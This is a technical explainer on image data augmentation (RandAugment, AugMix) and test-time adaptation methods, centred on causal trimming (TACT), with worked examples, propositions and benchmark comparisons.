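*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) aims to remove AutoAugment's separate search for two reasons. The search takes a lot of computation because it trains thousands of models until they stop improving (*Population Based Augmentation*, 2019). Also, augmentations chosen by searching with a small model and a small dataset may not suit larger ones.

To test this, they trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 and gave all the operations one shared strength, which they varied from 0 to 30. Wider networks did best with stronger alterations, and so did networks trained on more images. A strength found by searching with a small network and a few thousand images is therefore likely to be too low for the full task. Surprisingly, small datasets gained more accuracy from augmentation even though they did best at lower strengths. Cubuk and colleagues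 guess that strong distortion drowns out the little information in a small dataset.

They simplified AutoAugment in two ways. Every operation has the same chance of selection, which removes the learned probabilities, and a single number M sets the strength of all of them. A second number, N, says how many operations to apply in a row. The list has 14 entries: AutoAugment's operations without Invert, Cutout and SamplePairing, plus "identity", which does nothing. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

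```
operations = [identity, rotate, shear-x, ..., posterize]    (14 in all)
chosen     = N random draws from operations, repeats allowed
for each operation in chosen:
    image = operation(image, strength M)
```

With N = 2 there are 14² = 196 possible sequences, and only one, applying identity twice, is certain to leave the image unchanged. The user still has to choose N and M, but trying a handful of values is enough. For this reason, *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) calls RandAugment the first search-free method of its kind.

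This simplification lowered accuracy very little. When Cubuk and colleagues tuned Rotate's strength separately and left the other operations at the shared strength, accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved by only about 0.2 percentage points. Results for one network, Wide-ResNet-28-10, suggest that most of the benefit of AutoAugment's compute-intensive search comes from setting the overall strength correctly. The network's error on CIFAR-10 was 3.1% with flips, crops and Cutout alone, and adding AutoAugment policies with random operations, probabilities and strengths left it at 3.1%. RandAugment, which uses random operations but a tuned strength, gave 2.7%, and the full AutoAugment policy gave 2.6%.

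The best settings vary widely:

| Training data and network | N | M |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-2 (narrow) | 3 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 (wide) | 3 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 1 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 2 | 14 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2 | 9 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B5 (larger) | 2 | 17 |

Wiles and colleagues used N = 3 and M = 5 for all six of their datasets, with a list of 16 operations instead of 14. Cubuk and colleagues chose their values by accuracy on held-out images from the same dataset, so the table is a guide to training on unshifted data and doesn't show which values produce the most useful copies for adaptation.

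Suppose RandAugment, with the ResNet-50 settings N = 2 and M = 9, draws ShearX and then Brightness for the lighthouse photograph. ShearX at 9/10 of its range slants the picture by 0.27, so the top of a tower 200 pixels tall moves 54 pixels sideways and the tower leans by about 15°. Brightness multiplies every pixel value by 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.72. If the tower's white bands have the value 160 and the hazy sky behind them 180, the results are 275 and 310. Pixels can't exceed 255, so both become pure white and the outline of those bands disappears, even though the table lists Brightness under colour and tone.

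### What happens as M grows

For operations on position and angle, a larger M means a larger change. Rotate turns the image by 15° at M = 5, 27° at M = 9 and, if the scale continues past 10, 51° at M = 17. In training, accuracy rises with M up to a point and then falls. In adaptation, stronger augmentations expose more of the network's reliance on non-causal features, but they also damage causal features more often.

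For colour and tone, a larger M doesn't always mean a larger change. Taken literally, the published ranges make Solarize and Posterize weaker as M grows. Solarize inverts pixels above a threshold, and at M = 10 the threshold is 256, which no pixel exceeds. Posterize keeps 8 bits per colour at M = 10, which leaves the image unchanged. Color, Contrast, Brightness and Sharpness do nothing at M = 5, where their factor is 1, and lower values of M make an image greyer, flatter, darker or blurrier, respectively. Some software packages redefine these scales so that a larger M always means a larger change. The same N and M can therefore produce different copies in different packages, so reporting only those two numbers doesn't fully specify the augmentation.

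Applying more operations (raising N) has a similar effect to making each one stronger (raising M), because the changes accumulate. A moderate rotation, shear and translation applied in a row can push most of the object out of the frame.

### AugMix

AugMix is a third recipe, and MEMO, among other adaptation methods, uses it to make copies. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted varied copies without the damage that long chains of operations cause. Their solution is to make several short chains and average the results. For each copy, the software does the following:

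1. It builds three chains, each with one to three random operations at random strengths, and applies each chain to the original image.
2. It draws three random weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the three results pixel by pixel.
3. It draws a number m between 0 and 1 and blends the average with the original, which gets weight m.

Suppose a pixel has the value 200, and the three chains change it to 180, 60 and 220. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 90 + 18 + 44 = 152. If m = 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 152 ≈ 171, which is close to the original even though the second chain changed the pixel drastically. On average, the original makes up half of each copy. Mixing can also cause ghosting, such as a faint tilted lighthouse on top of the upright one.

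Hendrycks and colleagues took their operations from AutoAugment but left out Contrast, Color, Brightness, Sharpness and Cutout. They evaluated on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage. Some of the omitted operations resemble that damage, so including them would have made the test unfair.

During training, AugMix also penalizes the network when its predictions for the original image and two augmented copies disagree. MEMO uses only AugMix's steps for generating images, with its own loss.

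Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with each recipe and measured its error on ImageNet-C relative to that of AlexNet, an older network. The relative error was 80.6% with ordinary training, 72.7% with AutoAugment without the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions, and 68.4% with AugMix. So a recipe that a search tuned for clean images can also help on damaged ones, at least when the network trains on the altered copies with labels.

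## Causal trimming step by step

Causal trimming (TACT) uses altered copies of an image, made with AutoAugment and RandAugment, to correct the model's prediction. Liu and colleagues build on earlier findings that ordinary training usually teaches a network the causal features but gives non-causal features so much weight that they dominate the prediction. If that is right, a correction can leave the feature extractor unchanged and remove the non-causal part.

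### The algorithm

For each test image x, TACT goes through these steps:

1. Make n altered copies of x.
2. Run the feature extractor on the original and on every copy. This gives n + 1 representations, z for the original and z̃₁ to z̃ₙ for the copies, each a vector of d numbers (768 for the networks used here).
3. Subtract the mean of the n + 1 vectors from each of them and stack the results as the rows of a matrix D. The product Σ = DᵀD is, up to a constant factor, the covariance matrix. It records how strongly each pair of entries varies together across the copies.
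4. Compute the eigenvectors of Σ, which are the principal components e₁, e₂, …, e_d. They have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. The copies vary most along e₁, next most along e₂, and so on.
5. Trim the representation by subtracting its projections on the top m components: ẑ = z − Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ (z·eᵢ)eᵢ.
6. Trim the prototype q_j of every class j in the same way: q̂_j = q_j − Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ (q_j·eᵢ)eᵢ.
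7. Average the trimmed prototypes over the images in the batch, and add the result to a running average over all batches so far. After batch number i, the new average is (i − 1)/i times the old one plus 1/i times the result for this batch.
8. Score each class by the dot product of ẑ with its averaged prototype q̄_j, and output the class with the highest score.

The paper's formula for the mean in step 3 has a misprint. It multiplies the sum of the copies by n/(n + 1), but a mean requires 1/(n + 1).

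The user sets n, the number of augmented copies, and m, the number of components to remove. Liu and colleagues tried values of n from 2 to 256, doubling each time, and every m from 1 to 16. Because n + 1 points can vary in at most n directions, two copies can't supply 16 meaningful components. Small values of n often gave poor estimates of the directions, while 128 or more copies were enough. Removing only the first component often sufficed, but ImageNet-R gained from removing more.

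### An example with two numbers

Suppose a representation z has two entries, shape on axis 1 and colouring on axis 2, and the task has two classes, positive and negative. The difference between the class prototypes is Δq = (1, 1), and the network labels an image positive if z·Δq is above zero. A positive image with z = (1, −3) has the right shape but unusual colouring. Its score is 1 − 3 = −2, so the network wrongly labels it negative.

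Three recoloured copies have the representations (1.1, −1), (0.9, 1) and (1, 3). The mean of all four points is (1, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, −3), (0.1, −1), (−0.1, 1) and (0, 3), so

```
Σ = |  0.02   -0.2 |
    | -0.2    20   |
```

The larger eigenvalue of this matrix is 20.002 out of a total of 20.02, which means that the first component accounts for 99.9% of the variation. That component is e₁ = (−0.01, 1.00), almost exactly the colouring axis. The projection of z on it has length z·e₁ = −3.01, and trimming with m = 1 gives

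ẑ = (1, −3) − (−3.01)(−0.01, 1.00) = (0.97, 0.01).

The new score is 0.98, and the network now answers correctly.

The result depends on which features vary across the copies. Suppose the recipe shears and stretches the object instead, and the copies land at (−1, −3), (2, −3) and (4, −3). They vary only along axis 1, so e₁ = (1, 0) and the trimmed representation is (0, −3). Trimming has removed the shape information, and the score is −3, worse than before. Such copies can also make the network misclassify an image it would otherwise get right. A positive image at (1, −0.5) scores +0.5 without trimming. If its copies vary only in shape, trimming moves it to (0, −0.5), and its score falls to −0.5.

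### Three propositions

Liu and colleagues state the conditions for both outcomes for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Write the representation as z = Σαᵢeᵢ and the decision vector as Δq = Σγᵢeᵢ. Since the components are at right angles, the score is a sum with one term per component, z·Δq = Σαᵢγᵢ. It splits into a removed part and a kept part:

- R = y(α₁γ₁ + … + α_mγ_m)
- K = y(α_{m+1}γ_{m+1} + … + α_dγ_d)

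The original prediction is correct when R + K is positive, and the trimmed one when K is positive.

By Proposition 1, trimming corrects a wrong prediction if R < 0, K > 0 and |R| > |K|. This means that the removed components point to the wrong class, the remaining components point to the right one, and the removed ones outweigh the remaining ones. In the first example, R = −2.98 and K = +0.98, so all three conditions hold. For any wrong prediction, R + K is negative, so K > 0 already implies the other two conditions.

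Proposition 2 concerns how much causal information trimming can remove. It assumes an ideal decision vector Δp = Σηᵢγᵢeᵢ that uses only causal features and classifies every representation correctly. The factor ηᵢ rescales the learned weight on each component to the ideal weight. Let C be the ideal score, y Σηᵢαᵢγᵢ over all d components, and let C_m be the same sum over the top m. Δp still classifies the trimmed representation correctly if C_m < C, including when C_m is zero or negative. Trimming may therefore delete some causal evidence, as long as the rest still favours the right class. If the ideal vector in the example is (1, 0), which looks only at shape, then C = 1. The recoloured copies give C_m = 0.03, so the answer stays correct. The sheared copies give C_m = 1, so no causal evidence remains.

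Proposition 3 says when a correct prediction survives. One sufficient condition is R ≤ 0, meaning that the removed part didn't help. The alternative covers R > 0. In that case the trimmed representation must satisfy Proposition 2, and the learned vector must agree with the ideal one on the kept components:

sign(Σᵢ₌ₘ₊₁ᵈ ηᵢαᵢγᵢ) = sign(Σᵢ₌ₘ₊₁ᵈ αᵢγᵢ).

The image at (1, −0.5) with sheared copies has R = +1 and K = −0.5. It fails both conditions, because the removed part made the answer right and no causal evidence is left.

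The algebra is correct, but it mostly rearranges terms. A user can't check the sign of K without knowing the label, and none of the propositions bounds how often K is positive. They also don't show that the top components are non-causal, which depends on the augmentation. The proofs don't cover step 7, because they pair each representation with prototypes trimmed along that same image's directions.

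### Why the prototypes need averaging

Trimming the prototypes along an image's own directions doesn't change that image's scores. After step 5, ẑ has no component along e₁ to e_m. A prototype's components along those directions therefore add nothing to the dot product, and ẑ·q̂_j = ẑ·q_j for every class. In the first example, trimming turns Δq into (1.01, 0.01), and the score is still 0.98. Liu and colleagues use this identity as a step in their proof of Proposition 3, in the appendix.

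Any benefit from step 6 must therefore come from the directions of other images. Averaging works like a soft version of trimming. If a direction is among the top m for 30% of the images and at right angles to the top m for the rest, the averaged prototypes keep 70% of their original component along it. A direction that is unstable for many images therefore gets less weight for every image, including those whose own copies didn't show the instability.

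An example with three axes shows the effect. Let the entries be shape, colouring and line thickness, with decision vector (1, 1, 1), and take a positive drawing at (1, −3, −1.5). Its augmented copies vary mostly in colouring, so trimming one component gives (1, 0, −1.5), and the score of −0.5 is still wrong. Suppose colouring was the top direction for half the images in the stream and line thickness for the other half. Averaging their trimmed decision vectors gives (1, 0.5, 0.5), and the drawing's score becomes 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, which is correct.

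Liu and colleagues measured the two parts separately in an ablation. Birdcalls scores are macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the other scores are accuracy in percent.

| Variant | Birdcalls | Camelyon17 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 22.74 | 62.31 | 41.83 | 62.97 |
| Trimmed representation, original prototypes | 25.91 | 69.43 | 43.21 | 63.24 |
| Original representation, averaged trimmed prototypes | 27.36 | 64.74 | 42.24 | 63.03 |
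| Both (TACT) | 31.14 | 70.17 | 43.59 | 63.33 |

Trimming the representation alone provides 91% of the improvement on Camelyon17 and 78% on ImageNet-R. On Birdcalls it provides only 38%, and the averaged prototypes alone provide more. This may be because a change in microphone gain affects many recordings similarly, so one clip's directions are informative about another's, but the paper doesn't test this.

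### Results against other methods

The main experiments use ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Liu and colleagues compared TACT with three other gradient-free methods and seven that update the network with gradients. They ran each experiment three times, or ten for Birdcalls, and chose each method's settings by its score on the labelled test data (oracle selection).

| Method | What it does | Birdcalls | Camelyon17 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
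|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | | 22.74 | 62.31 | 41.83 | 62.97 |
| T3A | rebuilds prototypes from confident test images | 26.16 | 69.96 | 41.78 | 62.93 |
| LAME | adjusts the output probabilities | 23.66 | 62.38 | 41.77 | 63.00 |
| FOA | adds a tuned prompt to the input to match training statistics | 26.95 | 58.36 | 41.46 | 62.76 |
| TACT | trims representation and prototypes | 31.14 | 70.17 | 43.59 | 63.33 |
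| SHOT | retrains the feature extractor | 26.82 | 80.28 | 48.79 | 63.32 |
| Tent | lowers entropy | 23.16 | 62.29 | 42.08 | 63.09 |
| SAR | lowers entropy, with safeguards against noisy images | 23.16 | 62.30 | 42.58 | 62.97 |
| DeYO | lowers entropy on selected images | 23.29 | 69.64 | 46.87 | 62.96 |
| TAST | trains an added module on neighbours' labels | 26.08 | 83.01 | 41.09 | 62.84 |
| TSD | groups similar representations | 27.33 | 67.33 | 41.76 | 62.98 |
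| PASLE | refines uncertain labels in stages | 27.35 | 60.66 | 46.08 | 63.15 |
| TACT-adapt | retrains with TACT's predictions as labels | 31.25 | 83.70 | 48.81 | 63.44 |

TACT has the highest mean among the gradient-free methods on all four sets. On ImageNet-R it is the only one that improves on the unadapted network, by 1.76 points, or about 530 more correct answers among 30,000 images. On ImageNet-V2 it gains 0.36 points, or 36 images out of 10,000. Its 0.2-point lead over T3A on Camelyon17 is not meaningful, because T3A's score varied by about 2 points between runs. TACT's largest gain came on the fifth test set, the written comments. The copies of each comment added neutral sentences that mention demographic groups, and the lowest accuracy for any group of comments rose from 55.38% to 71.80%.

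TACT-adapt trains the network on the sum of two losses, L = L_CE(ŷ, y_TACT) + λL_IM(ŷ). The first, L_CE, is cross-entropy, which is low when the network's prediction ŷ agrees with TACT's label y_TACT. The second, L_IM, comes from SHOT and is low when predictions are confident on each image but spread over the classes as a whole. λ sets the weight of the second loss relative to the first.

On ImageNet-R, TACT-adapt scores 48.81 and SHOT 48.79, with spreads between runs of 0.05 and 0.08, so the two are tied. Both are more than 5 points ahead of plain trimming. Most of TACT-adapt's gain there seems to come from the gradient updates it shares with SHOT, not from better labels. Its lead over TAST on Camelyon17 is also within the spread. TACT-adapt has a clearer advantage on two other tasks. SHOT fell to 13.93% on the written comments, where TACT-adapt scored 71.98%, and on Birdcalls TACT-adapt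 was about 4 points ahead of the next-best gradient-based method.

Liu and colleagues repeated the gradient-free comparison with ViT-B/16, a version of the network with smaller patches. TACT again scored highest on Birdcalls (33.65, against 27.10 without adaptation) and, by narrow margins, on Camelyon17 and ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet-R, FOA scored highest with 47.53, against 45.59 for TACT and 44.06 without adaptation. FOA's score varied by 2.73 points between runs and TACT's by 0.01, so FOA looks much less predictable. Unlike TACT, FOA also uses statistics of the training data, which it computes from 32 training images.

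*NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler method. It keeps a running mean of the test representations and subtracts it from each new one, without any altered copies. On 512 images from ImageNet-R, this raised the accuracy of another ViT-Base network from 59.2% to 60.3%, with a margin of error of about a point. TACT's gain is somewhat larger, though the experiments aren't directly comparable. Before adaptation, the network in *NEO* was already 17 points more accurate than the ViT-B/32 of Liu and colleagues, so on this test set the choice of pretrained network matters about ten times as much as trimming.

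### One image at a time

Many adaptation methods break down when images arrive one at a time. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *The Batch Size Can Be One*. Methods that estimate the shift from statistics of the current batch get poor estimates from one image, and methods that learn from the network's own predictions can reinforce their mistakes until the network predicts only a few classes. On photographs with artificial fog, several recent methods collapsed in this way in up to two thirds of 100 runs. The paper's remedy, OriTTA, computes a fixed target point for each class from the frozen classifier before any test image arrives.

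TACT avoids both problems by estimating the directions from copies of the image itself and never updating the parameters. On ImageNet-R, Liu and colleagues measured 43.53% with a batch size of 1 and 43.59% with 64. Other sizes, both between these and above 64, gave similar results. The batch size affects only the running average. With a batch size of 1, an image's scores reflect only the directions of earlier images, whereas with 64 they also reflect those of the other 63 images in the batch. This difference hardly matters after a few hundred images.

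When images arrive one at a time, the first gains nothing from averaging, because the average contains only its own trimmed prototypes. It still benefits from the trimmed representation. In the first 100 steps on Camelyon17, TACT's accuracy was high from the start, whereas DeYO needed many updates to improve.

The order of the images could matter more than the batch size. Hwang and colleagues also test streams in which each class arrives as one long block. In such a stream, TACT's running average would at first contain only directions from one class. The average also gives every past batch the same weight, so after a change of hospital or camera the old directions would lose influence slowly. Murphy and colleagues have the same problem with their running mean and offer a version that gives recent images more weight.

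### What it costs

With n = 128, the 30,000 images of ImageNet-R require 3.87 million forward passes. Liu and colleagues measured the time and memory for the 724 clips of Birdcalls:

| Method | Time (seconds) | GPU memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| LAME | 7.34 | 667 |
| T3A | 7.67 | 667 |
| FOA | 16.83 | 667 |
| TACT, 128 copies | 112.22 | 1,750 |
| TACT, 256 copies | 170.00 | 2,966 |
| TACT, 512 copies | 323.62 | 5,398 |

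TACT takes almost 15 times as long as T3A with 128 copies and 42 times as long with 512. Going from 128 to 256 copies raised the time by only half, so part of the time doesn't grow with the number of copies. That part is likely step 4, in which the software decomposes a 768 by 768 matrix for every image. A standard shortcut is to get the same directions from the matrix of dot products between the centred representations, which is only 129 by 129 for 128 copies and takes roughly 200 times less arithmetic to decompose. Liu and colleagues name a faster decomposition as future work, but it wouldn't reduce the number of forward passes.

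Whether TACT is fast enough depends on how quickly the data arrives. A Birdcalls clip lasts five seconds and TACT with 128 copies needs 0.16 seconds to process it, so one graphics processor could follow about 30 microphones live. It could not keep up with a camera that delivers 30 images per second.

Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) give a rule for such cases in *Tempora*. Let α be the share of inputs that the system answers in time, and a₀ the accuracy of the unadapted network. If late answers are worthless, adaptation helps only if its accuracy on the inputs it does answer exceeds a₀/α. On ImageNet-R, where the unadapted network scores 41.83% and TACT scores 43.59%, TACT would have to answer more than 96% of the images in time. In *Tempora*'s tests on artificially damaged photographs, the method that won most often without a time limit lost 211 of 240 timed comparisons.

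Other corrections need less computation. Murphy and colleagues found that NEO added no measurable time or memory on a small embedded computer. *Test-Time Correlation Alignment* introduces LinearTCA, another linear correction that doesn't update parameters. It took 0.6% of the computing time of the best competing method.

### How far the assumptions hold

Liu and colleagues assume that the directions are linear and that the non-causal ones are at right angles to the causal ones. They didn't train their networks to meet either assumption, and they take the consistent gains as a sign that the method still works when the assumptions are violated.

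There is partial support for linear directions. If a change of style added the same vector to every representation, subtracting that vector would undo it. Murphy and colleagues compared representations of photographs before and after adding noise. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, rose from −0.44 to 0.51 after they subtracted the average shift, and to 0.64 after they also subtracted each class's own shift. So a large part of the change is common to all images, but a good deal is specific to each one. This suits TACT, which estimates directions for every image separately and uses common ones only through the averaged prototypes.

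The colouring and shape directions need to be at right angles, because otherwise deleting the colouring also deletes some of the shape. Suppose colouring lies along (0, 1) and shape along (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the colouring direction shortens the shape signal to (0.6, 0). With a decision vector of (−0.5, 1), the shape contributed −0.3 + 0.8 = +0.5 before trimming and contributes −0.3 afterwards, so a correct answer turns into a wrong one. A new classifier trained on the trimmed vectors could still use the remaining shape signal, but TACT only trims and averages the old prototypes.

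Ngweta, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations*, train a new classifier. They assume only that the representation is an invertible linear mixture of style and content, which allows slanted directions. From a set of images and restyled versions, they keep the directions that vary a lot overall but little between an image and its restyled version. A number λ sets how strictly they exclude style. On CIFAR-10, λ = 1 raised accuracy on rotated images from 67.8% to 73.7% and barely changed it on ordinary images, from 87.3% to 87.0%. Raising λ to 50 lowered both scores, to 71.0% on rotated images and 82.6% on ordinary ones. Removing style more strictly therefore also removed some content, and retraining the classifier did not make up for the loss.

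Liu and colleagues tried to drop the requirement that the directions be at right angles by replacing principal component analysis with independent component analysis, which looks for directions, at any angle, along which the data vary independently. On Birdcalls this scored 25.53, better than no adaptation (22.74) but well below the standard version (31.14). The lower score doesn't establish that the true directions are at right angles. Independent component analysis requires that the variation along each direction not follow a normal distribution, and Liu and colleagues suspect that their copies violate this.

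Trimming also assumes that zero is a neutral value, because step 5 removes the whole projection of z, not just its deviation from the mean of the copies. Removing the whole projection can help. If the copies of the image at (1, −3) land at (1, −2) and (1, −4), averaging the three representations gives (1, −3) again and the answer stays wrong, while trimming gives (1, 0) and corrects it. But suppose that ordinary photographs all have a colouring value near +5, and that the final layer subtracts a constant 5 from the score to compensate. A photograph at (1, 5) then correctly scores +1, and trimming lowers its score to −4.

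Murphy and colleagues show that under idealised training conditions the representations of the training data centre on zero. Hwang and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect this in real networks. Liu and colleagues avoid the issue in their propositions by dropping the constant term.

The most important assumption is that the augmentations leave causal content unchanged, because principal component analysis ranks directions only by variance. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* illustrates how much depends on the choice of augmentation.

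For that 2021 paper, researchers trained networks to give similar representations to altered views of the same picture, then measured how well they could recover the object's class and the background's hue from those representations, where a score of 1 is perfect. After training with colour changes, the score was 0.71 for class and 0.01 for hue. After training with large crops, the class score fell to 0.43 and the hue score rose to 1.00. The training discards information about whatever varies between the views, whether or not it determines the label.

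An image needs no trimming if the network already ignores the alteration, in which case the features of its altered copies should barely differ. Liu and colleagues therefore tested skipping trimming when the top components held less than a set share of the total variance. On Birdcalls, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 made no real difference (30.99 and 31.03), and 0.3 lowered the score to 28.03. This share is a poor measure of stability, however, because copies that differ very slightly, but all along one line, still have 100% of their variance in the first component.

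When Liu and colleagues augmented the Camelyon17 tissue patches with AutoAugment or RandAugment instead of stain changes, removing the first component made the network worse. They suspect that this component held important causal features, and for these two methods they kept it and removed components from the second onwards. They could see the problem because they had labels for the test patches.

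## Other ways to use altered copies, including copies that destroy the object

Causal trimming deletes the directions along which the representations of the copies differ. Other methods use the copies to retrain the network, average its predictions or estimate how likely a prediction is to be right. Some recent methods instead make copies in which nobody could recognise the object. If the network still predicts the same class from such a copy, the prediction probably depends on something other than the object as a whole.

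### Training on agreement between copies

MEMO, by Zhang and colleagues, adapts the network to each test image by lowering the entropy of its average prediction over altered copies of that image. It makes the copies with AugMix (64 for ResNet-50), takes one gradient step, classifies the original image with the updated network and then restores the old parameters.

Suppose a model gives lighthouse and castle probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) on one altered copy and (0.1, 0.9) on another. Each prediction has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.693, the highest possible for two classes.

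The gradient is zero in this exactly balanced case because the average prediction has maximum entropy. Adding a third copy at (0.6, 0.4) changes the average to (0.533, 0.467), with an entropy of 0.691. The gradient now pushes the predictions towards lighthouse on all three copies, including the one where castle had 90%. MEMO therefore amplifies whichever class has the highest average probability across the copies, even if that class is wrong.

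Zhang and colleagues tested MEMO on ResNet-50 and on RVT\*-small, a vision transformer designed for robustness. They compared it with plain averaging over the copies and with a small correction to the normalisation layers, which mixes 16 parts of the training statistics with one part from the test image. The ImageNet-C columns give error relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

| Method | ImageNet-R accuracy, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R accuracy, RVT\*-small | ImageNet-C error, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C error, RVT\*-small |
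|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.1 | 47.7 | 76.7 | 49.4 |
| Normalisation correction | 38.9 | 48.9 | 71.4 | 48.0 |
| Averaging | 38.7 | 51.0 | 77.9 | 53.0 |
| MEMO | 41.2 | 56.2 | 69.9 | 40.6 |

MEMO beats averaging in every column, and averaging worsens the results on damaged photographs. On ResNet-50, however, MEMO includes the normalisation correction, which alone accounts for 2.8 of the 5.1 points gained on ImageNet-R.

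Making the copies agree also adds only a little to MEMO's accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues minimised the entropy of each copy separately on RVT\*-small, ImageNet-R accuracy was 55.8%, 0.4 points below MEMO's. Minimising entropy on the original image alone gave 49.1%. Most of MEMO's gain over this baseline therefore comes from making the network confident on varied copies.

MEMO takes 0.97 seconds per image with 64 copies on ResNet-50, compared with 0.025 seconds for the normalisation correction. Much of that time goes into making the copies, which the software did one after another. Using four copies cut the time to 0.10 seconds and still gave a significant gain. Restoring the parameters after each image is necessary, because in early trials without this step MEMO tended to make the network predict the same class for every image.

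MEMO restores its original weights after each image, so it can't learn what many images have in common. Tent, which kept adapting on batches of 64, reached an ImageNet-C error of 54.4 with ResNet-50, far better than MEMO's 69.9. With RVT\*-small, MEMO did better, with an error of 40.6 compared with Tent's 46.8.

*TeST* (Sinha, Gehler and colleagues, 2022) adapts a trained network using 64 to 512 unlabelled images from the new source. It starts with two identical copies of the network, a teacher and a student, and trains them in two stages.

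In the first stage, the teacher processes a weakly and a strongly altered copy of each image. The weak copy is made with a random crop and a rotation of up to 10°, and the strong copy with RandAugment. A small additional network transforms the teacher's features for the weak copy, and the loss is the squared distance between the result and the teacher's features for the strong copy. This trains the teacher to represent both copies similarly.

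In the second stage, the teacher stays fixed and labels the images. The student learns to reproduce these labels, with an extra loss term that rewards low entropy. Because the teacher is fixed, the student's mistakes can't change its own targets, but the student still learns the teacher's mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues evaluated TeST on two tasks, drawing boxes around objects and assigning a class to every pixel, mostly in street scenes. The shifts included fog, new locations and a change from simulated to real images. TeST beat Tent and test-time training, and it roughly matched domain adaptation methods that had 5 to 10 times as many images from the new source. It also helped when there was no shift. These tasks differ from labelling a whole image, so the results are only indirect evidence of how TeST would perform on a test set like ImageNet-R.

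### Averaging and scoring without training

Averaging did poorly on ImageNet-C, but how well it works depends on the copies and on which predictions are averaged. Lin, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Class-Invariant Test-Time Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, make 100 slightly warped copies of each image. An elastic deformation moves every pixel by a small random amount, smoothed so that neighbouring pixels move together. A grid deformation shifts the points of a 4 by 4 grid and stretches the image between them. Their method, CI-TTA, discards predictions whose highest probability is below a threshold and averages the rest. If none remain, it uses the prediction for the original image.

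Suppose a model gives lighthouse a probability of 40% on the original image and 85%, 35% and 31% on three bent copies, with the rest going to castle. The average for lighthouse is 48%, so the answer is castle. A threshold of 70% on the top probability removes the three castle predictions, at 60%, 65% and 69%, and the answer changes to lighthouse. This filter helps if confident predictions are right more often than less confident ones, as they were in the tests by Lin and colleagues.

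The CI-TTA experiments used two collections that show the same classes in several styles, training on all styles but one and testing on the one left out. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and Office-Home contains art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. With ResNet-18 and ordinary training, CI-TTA raised average accuracy from 80.56% to 82.01% on PACS and from 63.41% to 63.64% on Office-Home. About three quarters of the PACS gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 71.06% to 75.45%.

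The filter's contribution varied with the training method. With ordinary training on PACS, averaging all the bent copies gave 81.86%, and the filter raised this by 0.15 points to 82.01%. That figure is the best result among five thresholds that Lin and colleagues compared, though the worst still gave 81.74%. For a network trained with DANN, a method that discourages features that reveal the data source, averaging added 0.09 points and the filter 0.97. Accuracy fell once the distortion went beyond a moderate level.

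Agreement between a network's predictions on altered copies can also show how much to trust a prediction, without changing the prediction. This is useful after adaptation, because lowering entropy makes a network overconfident. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, measured this overconfidence with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a network is 90% confident on each of 100 images and labels 70 correctly, the gap for that group is 20 points. Adapting with Tent to images with artificial noise tripled the calibration error.

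The method, SICL, makes 20 style variants of each image inside the network. The first layer outputs several grids of numbers, called channels. The mean and spread of each channel carry much of the image's colour and contrast, so SICL adds random noise to these two statistics and continues the forward pass. Its first estimate of confidence is the share of variants with the same predicted class as the original.

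A network that ignores the object and relies on the background can also give stable predictions under style changes. SICL corrects for this with 20 further variants, in which it adds noise to the pattern within each channel and so distorts the content. The final confidence is

confidence = (share of style variants with the same class) × (1 − share of content-distorted variants with the same class).

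If 18 of 20 style variants and 2 of 20 distorted variants keep the class, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If 16 of the 20 distorted variants keep it instead, the confidence drops to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

SICL's calibration error was 13 points lower than that of earlier calibration methods, averaged over three sets of damaged images, several networks and five adaptation methods. SICL had the lowest error in 63 of 72 comparisons. It doesn't change accuracy, so it helps with decisions that depend on the model's confidence, such as which tissue slides to send to a pathologist for a second look.

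### Copies that destroy the object

SICL's correction uses distorted content only to lower a confidence score, but DeYO ("Destroy Your Object"), the method from *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), uses it to choose which images the network should learn from. Earlier methods chose images whose predictions had low entropy, assuming that confident predictions are mostly right. This assumption fails on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background predicts the type of bird in training but is misleading in some groups of test images. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the most confident quarter of predictions was also the least accurate.

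A simple model explains how a confident prediction can do damage. Suppose an image has features v, and a linear classifier with weights θ gives it a score a = θ·v. The predicted class ŷ is +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise, and p is the probability of class +1. A gradient step of size η that lowers the entropy adds η·a·p(1 − p)·v to the weights. Let Δ be the average of v over test images of class +1 minus its average over those of class −1. The gap between the average scores of the two classes is θ·Δ, and the step changes it by

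η·|a|·p(1 − p) × ŷ(v·Δ).

The factors before the × are all positive, so the gap shrinks whenever ŷ(v·Δ) is negative. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* calls an image harmful when this happens.

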